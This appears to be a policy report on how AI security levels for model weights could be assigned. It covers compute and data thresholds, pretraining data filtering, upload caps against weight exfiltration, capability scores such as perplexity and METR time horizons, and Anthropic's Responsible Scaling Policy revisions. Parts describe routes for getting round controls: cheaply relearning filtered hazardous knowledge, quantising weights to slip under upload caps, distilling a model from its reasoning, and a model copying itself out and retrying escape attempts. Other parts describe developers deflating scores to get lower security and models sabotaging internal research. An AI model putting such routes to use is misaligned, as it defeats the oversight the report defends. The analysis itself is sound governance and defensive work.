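The revoked Executive Order 14110 used size more directly. Its definition of a "dual-use foundation model" required at least tens of billions of parameters, although its interim reporting rule relied on compute. A model with 8 billion parameters would have fallen outside the definition, however capable it was. The EU's approach is better because size can be a reason to examine a model more closely, but small models aren't excluded.

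### Quantity and content of data

D in the scaling law is the number of training tokens, regardless of what they contain. Ten trillion tokens of ordinary web pages and ten trillion that include detailed work on dangerous viruses give the same D. A trigger based on training data would therefore have to depend on content as well as quantity.

Executive Order 14110 relied partly on training data when it set a threshold of 10^23 FLOP for models trained primarily on biological sequences. Epoch AI's *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives* surveyed nearly a hundred models trained on such data. It found that more than a dozen were within a factor of ten of the threshold and that training compute had grown 8- to 10-fold a year on average.

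The biology threshold covered only models trained "primarily" on biological data, which left a large gap. Public databases held about 7 billion distinct protein sequences, or about 2 trillion tokens if the average sequence has 300 amino acids and each amino acid counts as a token. Epoch AI notes that a general model trained with 10^25 FLOP typically sees around ten trillion tokens. Such a model could learn from every known protein sequence, and only a fifth of its data would be biological. It would use a hundred times the compute in the biology threshold and still be exempt, because the general threshold was 10^26 FLOP.

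"Biological" was also a poor description of the hazard. In UniProtKB, one of the main protein databases, 97% of entries come from cellular organisms such as animals, plants and bacteria, and 2% come from viruses. A large model trained only on plant proteins would have had to be reported, but a general model also trained on the genomes of dangerous viruses might not have been.

Newer proposals classify the data by how much harm it could enable. One framework sorts pathogen data into five Biosecurity Data Levels. More than 100 researchers have endorsed the framework, which would protect certain pathogen data much as hospitals protect sensitive health records, according to Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026).

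*A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026), from NTI, a US non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, applies a similar idea to the models themselves. Its four risk levels run from very low (such as a tool that predicts how proteins interact) to high (such as a model trained on the genomes of high-risk pathogens and on data about what they do). Training data can reasonably help sort specialised tools like these. It would probably work less well for general-purpose models, because most are trained on so much text that it will include some hazardous material.

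### Filtering out hazardous data

If hazardous data makes a model more dangerous, removing it might justify a lower security level. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of removal by training several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. A keyword filter flagged documents containing at least two terms on a list drawn from papers on hazardous biology. The strictest version removed every flagged document, about 8% of the main training set. A milder version used a small classifier to keep harmless flagged documents in the last phase of training.

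The researchers then asked biology questions relevant to weapons, scoring each possible answer separately so that the models could not compare the options. The filtered models did no better than chance, and filtering did not measurably reduce their unrelated abilities. The researchers also tried to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning the models on up to 305 million tokens of relevant papers. The filtered models resisted this for up to 10,000 training steps, whereas several hundred steps can usually undo safeguards added after training.

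Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, compared removing individual tokens from training data with removing whole documents, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. With token filtering, the largest model predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the compute. With document filtering, the fraction was about 1/30. Both methods worked better on larger models.

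These results look less reassuring if someone steals the weights. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, removed viral proteins from the training data of models with up to 3 billion parameters. This made the models worse at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins, but fine-tuning on the missing sequences restored the ability for at most about $80 in chip time. The same researchers estimate that undoing the filtering in *Deep Ignorance* would cost less than $100 if the attacker already had suitable data.

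The amount of data an attacker needs is less certain. In *DETER* (2026), a filtered model with about a billion parameters needed 100,000 tokens of medical text to predict such text as well as an unfiltered one. The *Deep Ignorance* experiment used 305 million tokens. Part of the difference may be that predicting medical prose is easier to relearn than answering specialised questions.

An attacker may not need to fine-tune the model. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models answered questions well when the prompt included a paper's abstract containing the answer. Filtering may also work better for some dangers than for others. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) cites an attempt at filtering that was ineffective for gpt-oss, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that filtering seems to work better for broad fields of knowledge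 than for narrow behaviours. Hacking knowledge would be difficult to filter because much of it is also part of ordinary programming.

For a developer that keeps its weights secure, filtering the training data is a useful barrier against customers who want dangerous advice. But it is a weak reason to lower the security level, because a thief who has the weights, the right papers and some skill needs few other resources to undo it. A criminal group or a state would have the papers and the skill, though an amateur might not.

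*Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes an alternative to data filtering that confines chosen knowledge to certain parameters during training, so that the developer can remove it afterwards. One training run produces one version of the model with the knowledge and one without it. So far the evidence comes from models of 64 million and 254 million parameters, with Spanish and Wikipedia's biology articles standing in for dangerous material. If the method works at larger scales, the two versions could need different security levels despite sharing the same training data and compute.

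An outside inspector would need access to the training data to verify a developer's filtering, and companies usually treat that data as a trade secret. The computing cost would be manageable. O'Brien and colleagues filtered 550 billion tokens in about a day and a half on 80 H100 chips. At that rate, filtering 15 trillion tokens would take about 79,000 chip-hours, or roughly $300,000 at the $4 per chip-hour that Maiwald and colleagues assume.

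### How size protects the weights

Parameter count is a poor way to choose a security level, but it directly affects how well some controls work. Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* points out that model weights are far larger than most secrets, such as emails or source code. A cap on the total data leaving a server might therefore stop a thief with complete control of the server from stealing the weights, while still letting customers receive their answers.

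The SL5 Task Force applies this idea to its weight enclaves. Because hardware enforces the cap, it still holds if monitoring fails to detect a theft. The developer sets the cap according to the model's size and the expected attacker. The Task Force has not yet chosen figures, but a cap of 1 GB a day illustrates the effect.

| Parameters | Bits per parameter | File size | Time to leave at 1 GB a day |
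|---|---|---|---|
| 1 trillion | 16 | 2 TB | 2,000 days |
| 1 trillion | 8 | 1 TB | 1,000 days |
| 1 trillion | 4 | 500 GB | 500 days |
| 30 billion | 4 | 15 GB | 15 days |

The same cap gives the developer nearly three years to detect the theft of the 1 TB model but only about two weeks for the 15 GB one. A thief inside the enclave could also quantise the weights before sending them, so the developer should base the cap on the smallest useful version of the model rather than the file it normally stores, which may be several times larger.

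The developer could lower the cap for a small model, but making the 15 GB file take 1,000 days would require a cap of 15 megabytes (MB) a day. At about four bytes per token, that is less than 4 million tokens of uncompressed text a day for all the researchers and automated agents using the model, and a busy laboratory could easily need more.

The SL5 Task Force's draft assumes that protected models are much larger than the outputs that need to leave the enclave, and calls for alternative controls where this is not true. It also suggests ways to reduce the outgoing data. A company can combine results inside the enclave, remove a model's written reasoning from its answers, or send out only the plan for an experiment and have a less capable model run the experiment outside.

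Removing the reasoning also keeps a thief from using it to train a copy of the model. If DeepSeek's 800,000 examples averaged 5,000 tokens each, they would total about 16 GB of text, which could be taken out in 16 days under a cap of 1 GB a day. A cap that protects a very large weights file may therefore still allow someone to distil much of the model's ability.

Size also affects how easily a thief, or a model that has copied itself out, can run the copy. Running a 1 TB model takes at least 13 chips with 80 GB of memory each, while a 15 GB model fits on one good consumer graphics card. A state or a well-funded criminal group could easily rent that many chips, but the smaller model would be much easier to run unnoticed.

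The smaller of two equally dangerous models therefore needs tighter controls on who can reach it and what can leave the enclave. A standard that put small models at lower levels would loosen those controls.

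## Can a single capability score decide the level?

Training compute, parameters and data all describe how a developer made a model. A containment standard could instead use a single score for how capable the model is. That score would have to be comparable across companies, hard to manipulate and available early enough to act on. It would also have to rise with the model's danger as well as its general skill.

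Three scores are serious candidates for deciding the level. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. OpenAI's chief scientist proposed it in November 2026 as a basis for shared limits on AI development. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines the results of many tests, and METR's time horizon measures the length of the tasks a model can complete.

### How perplexity works

A language model gives a probability to every token that could come next in a text. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, takes the sentence "I really like chocolate" as an example. A tester shows the model "I really like" and looks up the probability it gave to "chocolate", then does the same for the other tokens. Averaging the negative natural logarithms of these probabilities gives the log-perplexity,

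L = −(1/T) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_T),

where T is the number of tokens the model has to predict and p₁ to p_T are the probabilities it gave to the tokens that actually came next. Perplexity itself is e^L. Log-perplexity is the same quantity as the loss in DeepMind's scaling law.

Suppose a model gives "really" a probability of 0.3, "like" 0.7 and "chocolate" 0.4. The negative logarithms are 1.20, 0.36 and 0.92, so their average, the log-perplexity L, is 0.83 and the perplexity is about 2.3. This is the same average uncertainty as a choice among 2.3 equally likely tokens. A perfect predictor would have a log-perplexity of 0.

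Predicting text well is equivalent to compressing it. A token with probability p needs at least −log₂ p bits of storage, so a better predictor can store the same text in fewer bits (Greene, 2026, *Compression and Intelligence*). To do that, it has to learn more of the regularities in the text.

### OpenAI's figures and proposed limits

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that surprising new abilities come mainly from progress on compression. He therefore proposed using perplexity to compare developers and inform shared safety standards, and published OpenAI's own scores. OpenAI has tracked perplexity since at least 2019, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). Since GPT-3.5 it has tested its models on internal code that it keeps out of their training data. It scores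 each model after pre-training, before any further training.

The log-perplexities in the table come from overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), a summary of the essay. The other two columns are converted from them. The last column is e^(−L), the geometric mean of the probabilities assigned to the right tokens.

| Model or stage | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Typical probability of the right token |
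|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.69 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.48 | 40% |
| First groundbreaking results in mathematics | 0.76 | 2.14 | 47% |
| Range where Pachocki expects further transformative abilities | 0.68–0.70 | 1.97–2.01 | 50–51% |

GPT-3.5 and a model that could solve open mathematical problems are only 0.23 apart on this scale, so setting a threshold on it would require very precise measurement.

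The score has also started to change much faster. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fits two straight lines to OpenAI's figures for its models. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. Going from 0.76 to 0.70 would take more than two and a half years at the earlier rate, but under five months at the later one. That is far too little time to build an SL5 facility, so a standard that used this score would have to act on forecasts of it.

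Pachocki proposes that developers commit to common limits based on perplexity and other measurements. They would not cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a concrete milestone. One possible milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring (checking a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour). Pachocki did not say where the first limit should be or when it should take effect, as Stanciuc (2026) noted in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*.

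On 30 November Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Greg Brockman, its president, took up the idea. The Next Web reported that they wanted companies to agree on evolving limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit. They suggested perplexity as the measure. They also wrote that OpenAI had paused the training and evaluation of its top models in September, putting it at a real competitive disadvantage. Under Pachocki's plan, companies would check each other's safety claims, but The Rupture Brief found that neither essay included an outside verifier.

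These limits would govern whether a company may build a more capable model. A containment standard could use the same scale to set a model's security level, for example by requiring SL4 for any model with a log-perplexity below 0.75.

Pachocki concedes that letting a model reason before it answers does not lower its perplexity, although it can greatly improve the answers. He does not know what abilities will appear between 0.68 and 0.70, and thinks companies may not be testing for them today. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI also admits its set of held-out code is small. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of OpenAI's curve is partly an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but considers it possible.

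### Abilities added after pre-training

Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He argued that loss does not measure the abilities that reinforcement learning adds, that different companies' scores are not comparable, and that a limit on loss would push companies towards more reinforcement learning. He still called loss an excellent research tool, published Anthropic's own loss curve and offered to work on shared measures.

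Models with nearly the same loss can differ substantially in capability. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1, an early reasoning model, both have a loss (log-perplexity) near 0.904, but GPT-4o scores 127 on Anthropic's internal capability index and o1 scores 142.5. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) makes the same comparison with o3, a later reasoning model, which has roughly the same loss as GPT-4o and scores 149. Reinforcement learning accounts for much of the difference.

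Mowshowitz notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, also have similar losses. On the public version of the Epoch index, GPT-4 scores 126 and GPT-5.2 scores 152, a gap more than three times the one between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. A rule that used loss alone would have assigned GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 about the same security level.

This second comparison may be unreliable because OpenAI changed its tokeniser, the program that divides text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and may not have corrected the scores for the change. Kaplan's comparison probably avoids the problem because GPT-4o and o1 both came after the change.

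Kaplan's point about incentives matters at least as much for containment. If a limit covers only pre-training, companies will look for more gains from reinforcement learning, which he thinks may be the more dangerous path. Under a containment standard with the same gap, a developer could stop pre-training just short of the SL4 threshold, add the missing ability through reinforcement learning, and keep the finished model at SL3, because the score would not include the added ability.

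Companies could also use a pause to find better training methods, so the next model might exceed the limit by a wide margin. In a comment on Davidmanheim's (2026) *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...*, a forum post about Pachocki's plan, Zach Stein-Perlman added that China might steal those methods and end the pause. A limit on finished models would therefore need strong protection for both research insights and model weights.

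### Comparing scores between companies

Log-perplexity is an average per token, so it depends on how a model's tokeniser divides the text. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which makes the Anthropic models' scores look better.

For example, suppose two models predict the same 4,000-character file equally well, and the negative logarithms add up to 800 for each. The first model's tokeniser divides the file into 1,000 tokens, so its log-perplexity is 0.80. The second's divides it into 1,250 tokens, so its log-perplexity is 0.64. The second model would seem to have passed the range where Pachocki expects transformative abilities, although it predicts the file no better than the first.

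Several OpenAI employees quickly pointed out an easy solution to this problem, which is to divide the total by the number of characters. Both models then get the same score, about 0.29 bits per character.

The choice of text is a harder problem. OpenAI and Anthropic each test their models on their own code. A repetitive codebase is easier to predict than a varied one, so the curves show each company's progress but not which company is ahead. A common standard would need a common text that no developer had trained on. An outside body could hold the text, run it through each model at the developer's secure site, and take away only the score. It would have to replace the text from time to time, then score some older models on the new text to connect the two scales.

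An outside body would also make manipulation harder. A containment standard gives developers a reason to make their models look weaker, whereas the usual worry with AI tests is inflated scores, for instance because the answers have leaked into the training data. Stein-Perlman thought it would be easy to worsen a model's perplexity while barely harming the abilities the developer cares about. Davidmanheim agreed that a developer could do this on a known set of text, but thought perplexity was still harder to game than most alternatives.

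They may both be right, because a developer that writes its own test knows which kind of text to neglect. A secret test covering many kinds of text and code would be much harder to fail deliberately without making the model worse in general.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Test results show what a model can do after all its training, including reinforcement learning. But developers use different tests, and old tests become too easy. Epoch AI addresses this with item response theory, a statistical method from educational testing that lets examiners compare students who took different exams.

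The index gives each model an ability C. It gives each benchmark, meaning a standard set of test questions, a difficulty D and a slope a. The model's expected score on the benchmark is

1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D))).

A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope determines how quickly scores rise as ability increases. The table shows the expected scores on three imaginary benchmarks, each with a slope of 0.1.

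| Model's ability | Easy benchmark (D = 110) | Medium benchmark (D = 140) | Hard benchmark (D = 170) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 130 | 88% | 27% | 2% |
| 140 | 95% | 50% | 5% |
| 150 | 98% | 73% | 12% |
| 160 | 99% | 88% | 27% |

The medium and hard benchmarks separate the two strongest models, but the easy one hardly does. In practice nobody knows the abilities, difficulties or slopes in advance, so a computer searches for the values that best reproduce all the known scores at once. If one model was tested only on the easy and medium benchmarks and another only on the medium and hard ones, the medium benchmark allows the two to be compared. The scale has no natural unit, so Epoch AI fixes it by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

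*Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a page of notes on Anthropic's evaluations of Claude Mythos Preview, explains that the index can estimate a model's score from any subset of its benchmarks, so a standard could retire outdated tests and keep the same scale. An independent group publishes the index and applies it to models from many companies, which also makes its scores easier to compare across companies than perplexity.

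Epoch AI's capability scores have wide margins of error for setting levels. In its December 2025 figures, six models scored within half a point of 145, including OpenAI's o4-mini at 144.9 and Alibaba's Qwen3-Max at 145.3. The interval for Qwen3-Max ran from 139.5 to 152.5, and the other five intervals also included 145. A threshold of 145 would have separated these models largely by chance. A standard could use the top of each model's interval to reduce the risk of protecting a model too weakly. This would also give developers a reason to supply more test results.

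Scores also depend on the model's reasoning effort setting, which Epoch AI lists for many models (for example, "high" for GPT-5). A developer that wanted a lower security level could submit results from a lower setting, even though a thief with enough chips could run the model at the highest. A standard would have to require tests at the highest setting and let someone outside the company run at least some of them.

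Anthropic has built its own version of the index. It draws on about 300 models, mostly from Epoch's public data, and hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks, according to *Epoch AI*, another page of the same notes. Relatively few results link the internal and public data, so the scores are not directly comparable with Epoch's.

Anthropic has used this version to track the pace of progress, including in its evaluations of Mythos Preview. METR later used it to study whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that METR thought AI had probably caused much of the acceleration, but that METR had no decisive evidence.

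Private benchmarks are less likely to leak into other companies' training data, and a developer can make them hard enough for its newest models, but outsiders cannot repeat the tests. METR was free to state its main conclusions about risk in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. An internal index can help a company decide when to investigate a model further, but it gives a regulator little basis for accepting a lower security level.

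### METR's time horizon

METR's score has a more concrete meaning than the other two. METR times people on each task in a large set, mostly from software engineering and research. It then gives a model the same tasks and fits a curve to the results. The model's score, called its time horizon, is the task length, in human working time, at which the curve predicts a 50% chance of success.

The curve has the same S-shape as the one in the Epoch index, with the length of the task as its difficulty:

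P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−b(log₂ h − log₂ t))),

where t is the human time for the task, h is the time horizon and b is the slope. If h is four hours and b is 1, the model should complete 88% of one-hour tasks, 50% of four-hour tasks and 12% of 16-hour tasks. A four-hour horizon does not mean that the model can work reliably for four hours, or that it takes four hours to do the work.

The right success rate for containment depends on the danger, even though 50% is a natural midpoint. A model attempting to escape might need to succeed only once. If it had a 12% chance each time and could make ten independent attempts unnoticed, its overall chance would be about 72%. The 50% horizon therefore understates the danger of an attack that can fail harmlessly and be tried again, though it may overstate the danger of a task where one mistake would expose the attacker.

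Time horizons have grown quickly. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists about 4.9 hours for Claude Opus 4.5, 5.9 for GPT-5.2 and 12 for Claude Opus 4.6. For an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, the figure was "at least 16 hours", with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. Sixteen hours was the upper end of what METR's tasks could measure. When METR (2026) released a larger set of tasks in January, it already warned that relatively few of them were beyond the latest models. If a model succeeds at nearly every task, there are few failures to help locate the 50% point on the curve.

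The top of that interval is about six and a half times the bottom. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives a doubling time of four months for METR's original plot. At that rate, the interval covers almost eleven months of progress. A standard with thresholds at 10, 20 and 40 hours could have put Mythos Preview in any of four levels.

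METR has since tried to raise the ceiling by adding much longer and more open-ended tasks, as described in its update *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Some abilities continued to improve exponentially, but models did less well on work that needs judgement. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A long horizon on coding tasks, where a computer can check the answer, is therefore weak evidence that a model can manage an open-ended operation of the same length.

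The human completion times are another source of error. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in these times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But an error as large as the typical difference between two people would change a model's horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and counting people's failed attempts raised horizons by 28% to 47%. The trend may therefore be good enough for planning when stronger security will be needed, even though an individual model's horizon is too uncertain to decide its level.

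METR's independence makes its figures harder for a developer to manipulate and easier to compare across companies. But METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the organization has limited capacity, so it measures some models well after their release and may skip others entirely. If a standard depended on the time horizon, METR or a similar body would need access to every model before deployment and far more staff.

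### General ability and specific dangers

Perplexity is the only one of the three scores that a developer can measure during pre-training. Kaplan notes that developers can also use loss to forecast how strong a model will be when pre-training ends. The other two scores require a model that can already take tests or carry out tasks, so developers get them too late to decide how to protect the weights during most of the training run.

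The three scores can also show different rates of progress. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index began rising 90% faster in April 2024, around when developers turned to reasoning models. OpenAI's loss curve hardly moved in that period and then fell sharply in 2026. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report, describes METR's possible explanation for why the 2026 break does not appear in Epoch's index or METR's own. Models may differ in how well they use additional output tokens, which perplexity does not measure. METR presented this as a hypothesis that had received less review than its usual research.

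None of these scores includes a threshold above which a model is dangerous. Mowshowitz quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, as saying that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which point on OpenAI's scale. A regulator could see in hindsight that models began solving open mathematical problems at 0.76, but it would have no comparable way to predict the score at which a future model could help someone build a biological weapon. Hooker's complaint that governments had not justified their compute thresholds applies here too.

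A general score also averages abilities that matter to different thieves. Two models could both score 145 on the Epoch index even though one was better at finding software flaws and the other at advising on laboratory work. The time horizon is more relevant to the dangers of escape and automated AI research, because its tasks involve long stretches of work on a computer. It is less useful for judging how well a model could advise a novice working with a pathogen. A specialised protein model might be dangerous yet unable to take most of the tests behind either score.

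General scores are more useful for deciding when to test for specific dangers. A developer could repeat its tests of dangerous abilities whenever loss had fallen by a set amount during pre-training, or whenever a later version scored several points higher on the index. An error of a few points would then make a test happen earlier or later, but wouldn't directly change how well the developer guarded the weights.

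A general score is also a poor basis for exemptions like the one in the EU's code of practice for models less capable than a freely available one. In Epoch's December 2025 figures, Claude Opus 4 scores 143.1, and an open model that Alibaba released in July 2025 scores 145.3. Under an exemption based only on this index, Anthropic could have stopped protecting Opus 4's weights two months after releasing it. But Anthropic had put Opus 4 under ASL-3 because it might help someone make chemical or biological weapons, and the index does not show whether Alibaba's model could give the same help.

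## What happened when developers tied safeguards to capability thresholds?

Anthropic put Opus 4 under ASL-3 because of a rule that ties security to particular dangerous abilities rather than general scores. It first published that rule in September 2023, in its Responsible Scaling Policy. It has since revised the policy eight times and kept a public log of the changes, which makes the policy the best-documented trial of a tiered containment standard. Google DeepMind and OpenAI have similar frameworks.

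### The levels of 2023

The first version sorted models into AI Safety Levels. ASL-1 was for systems with no meaningful risk of catastrophe, such as a chess program. ASL-2 covered the chatbots of the time, which might give out dangerous information but nothing much more useful than a search engine would find. A model reached ASL-3 if it substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse or showed a low level of ability to act on its own. Anthropic had not yet defined the tests for ASL-4 but promised to do so before training any ASL-3 model.

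Each level had its own security measures and limits on use. Anthropic also committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. That commitment lasted until early 2026, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by GovAI, a research institute that studies AI governance.

The policy required Anthropic to repeat its tests whenever effective compute had grown fourfold, and every three months to catch improvements in fine-tuning and tools. Anthropic also had to use 1% of compute for elicitation and keep a sixfold buffer of effective compute between its models and the next level. With that buffer, a model at a sixth of the effective compute of the next level could grow fourfold before its next test and still have a factor of 1.5 to spare for better ways of using it.

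The current policy gives a ninefold rise in effective compute per year as an example of ordinary progress. At that rate, effective compute grows fourfold in about seven and a half months. If progress were twice as fast, at 81-fold a year, a fourfold increase would take less than four months.

### Looser testing rules in 2024

After a year, Anthropic listed the ways it had fallen short of its own policy. It had finished one round of tests three days late. Some tests had left out basic elicitation techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several answers. In one area, Anthropic had not designed the tests to establish the sixfold buffer and had relied on observation and rough predictions. It judged that none of these lapses had created more than minimal risk.

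Anthropic relaxed the rules in the second version of its policy, in October 2024. It kept the fourfold interval but lengthened the time limit from three months to six, because the shorter deadline had led teams to test often at the expense of testing well. It also dropped the buffer and the 1% rule. Testers now had to match the effort they would expect from real adversaries and estimate informally how further scaling would affect the results.

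A delay of three days matters little, and the longer interval was probably an improvement. Losing the buffer is more serious because it was the main protection against a model crossing a threshold between tests. Anthropic argued correctly that nobody could yet say with confidence how large the buffer should be, but uncertainty about a safety margin is usually a reason to keep a generous one. Outsiders could also check the sixfold figure, unlike an informal estimate.

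Until the same revision, in October 2024, an ASL described both a model and its safeguards. Afterwards it meant only a set of safeguards, and a separate list of capability thresholds determined when Anthropic needed them. A model could then require ASL-3 security with only ASL-2 limits on use, or the reverse. Anthropic also stopped relying on tests fixed in advance, because they might miss a new danger or set off a false alarm. Instead, it would have to make the case that a model was far enough from each threshold.

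At this point Anthropic dropped one of its original triggers for ASL-3, a model's ability to copy itself and survive on its own. It now thought that this ability, at the level it had first considered, did not call for ASL-3 safeguards. Reaching that level would only prompt more tests and faster preparation. This was a notable retreat for a containment standard, because self-copying is the ability most directly connected with escape.

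In March 2025 Anthropic also dropped its promise to define the next level's tests before reaching the current level. Anthropic explained in the change log that capability thresholds "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels". This complicates any tiered standard, since one model may be strong in biology and weak at AI research while another is the opposite. But a thief who copies a model's weights gets all of its abilities, so the most dangerous one should decide the security level for the weights. Limits on use can still vary from one ability to another.

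### ASL-3 in practice

Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards as a precaution when it released Opus 4 on 22 May 2025. It could not show that the model had crossed the capability threshold for biological weapons, but it could no longer rule this out.

Eight days earlier, Anthropic had narrowed the list of people whom ASL-3 security had to stop. The requirement had previously excluded only highly sophisticated insiders under a state's control, but the change excluded all sophisticated insiders and all insiders working for a state. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research complained that Anthropic had quietly weakened the requirement just before having to meet it.

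Anthropic justified the change by pointing to the dangers ASL-3 was meant to address. The biological danger came from many people having a model without effective safeguards. Anthropic thought this was more likely to result from a jailbreak (a way of prompting the model that defeats its safeguards) than from theft, and few employees were in a position to steal the weights. The danger from automated research came from a model sabotaging work inside the company, which doesn't require theft.

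The argument about biology is weaker than it looks. A developer can fix a jailbreak once it learns of it, but a single employee who published the weights would permanently give everyone an unguarded copy. Anthropic may still have been right that the chance of this was small, but the timing prevents outsiders from telling whether the company changed its view of the danger or fitted the standard to the security it already had.

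ASL-3 was still the most successful part of the policy. Under Anthropic's rules at the time, the company could not deploy a model past the threshold, or even store its weights, unless the ASL-3 safeguards were in place. Anthropic (2026) credited the standard with forcing the company to build better classifiers, smaller models that screen questions and answers for dangerous content. The whole standard was also affordable. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of the policy's first version, and some companies installed comparable filters for dangerous biological content.

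Those results came under three favourable conditions, none of which held for ASL-4. Anthropic had described ASL-3 in detail well in advance, the standard was meant to stop attackers with modest resources, and one company could pay for the protections by itself.

### The rewrite of February 2026

In version 3.0, Anthropic stopped trying to specify the higher levels and gave three reasons. Its tests had left it in a "zone of ambiguity" about whether models had crossed the thresholds, which made it hard to persuade anyone else to act. American politics had turned against regulation. And the strictest safeguards might be impossible for one company to achieve, as RAND had concluded about SL5.

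Anthropic wrote that it could have defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 in ways that were easy to satisfy, but that this would have undermined their purpose. Instead, it divided the policy into a list of what it plans to do regardless of its competitors and a list of what it thinks the whole industry should do, which it "cannot commit to following" by itself. It dropped the old levels, along with the promise to pause until the safeguards were ready.

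Anthropic also dropped its fixed lists of controls for future levels because it had found them "overly rigid". At each threshold, a developer should now make a strong argument that a given class of people, or the model itself, is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic now uses the term ASL only for the protections on existing models. It acknowledges a drawback of this flexibility, which is that companies may have very different ideas of a good argument. It would prefer to have outside bodies judge the arguments.

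Two of the industry recommendations mention a security level. Anthropic thinks that developers would probably need security roughly in line with SL4 in these cases:

- A model can replace the scarce experts needed to develop a new chemical or biological weapon, with consequences at least comparable to those of COVID-19.
- AI can fully automate the work of a top research team, or dramatically speed it up.

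The second recommendation also covers insiders, up to and including the chief executive, whom the 2025 version of ASL-3 had left out.

Neither recommendation makes SL4 an absolute requirement. The right level depends on the strongest plausible attacker outside a credible safety regime, and companies or countries inside such a regime would not have to guard their weights against each other. An international agreement could therefore lower the security level a model needs even if its abilities had not changed. That makes the level harder to assign, because someone has to decide which governments to trust.

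Anthropic recommends SL4 to its industry but commits itself to something closer to SL3. For models that could help develop new weapons, it promises protections at least as strong as ASL-3, applied to a wider range of uses. For automated research, it promises ambitious security projects but doesn't specify what security level they should reach.

The main defence of this arrangement is that catastrophic risk depends on what every developer does. If a careful company stops while others continue, the least careful companies set the pace of development, and the careful one loses its influence and its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen when it rewrote the policy, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

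This defence works better for pausing than for security. A company that guards its weights well can continue training, although SL4 would slow it down. The argument has some force where several companies hold equally dangerous models, because a thief will go to the least protected one, but it has none for a model that is well ahead of its rivals. Anthropic accepts this in an appendix. If it has, or will soon have, a model that crosses the automated research threshold, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay development until it can make a strong case for safety. It will also delay if all its relevant competitors have strong protections and its own are worse.

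Both conditions require Anthropic to know a lot about its competitors, and it expects to lack this information often. In a market with three closely matched companies, the first condition may never hold.

Chris Painter, METR's policy director, who had seen a draft of the new policy, told *Time* magazine that Anthropic seemed to be moving into triage because methods for assessing and reducing risk were not keeping up with the models. He also worried that without clear thresholds the danger could build up gradually, without any single moment setting off an alarm. The new policy kept thresholds, but crossing one no longer stops anything automatically.

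Anthropic replaced the hard commitments with public goals that it grades itself, and some of these seem to have worked. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that in October 2026 the company completed an automated system for finding jailbreaks in its biological filters, nearly three months ahead of schedule. The target was to match everything that outside participants in its reward programme could find. Such a goal is useful and, at least for the company, easy to check, but it concerns misuse by customers. Anthropic is much further from completing its goals for isolating the weights.

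### Redefining the threshold for automated research

The threshold that mattered most in 2026 concerned AI's ability to speed up AI research. Anthropic has also rewritten this threshold more often than any other.

| Date | What the threshold required |
|---|---|
| October 2024 | AI that can significantly advance AI development |
| March 2025 | Two thresholds: fully automating entry-level AI research, and dramatically accelerating the growth of effective compute |
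| February 2026 | Among other things, AI that compresses two years of 2018–2024 progress into one |
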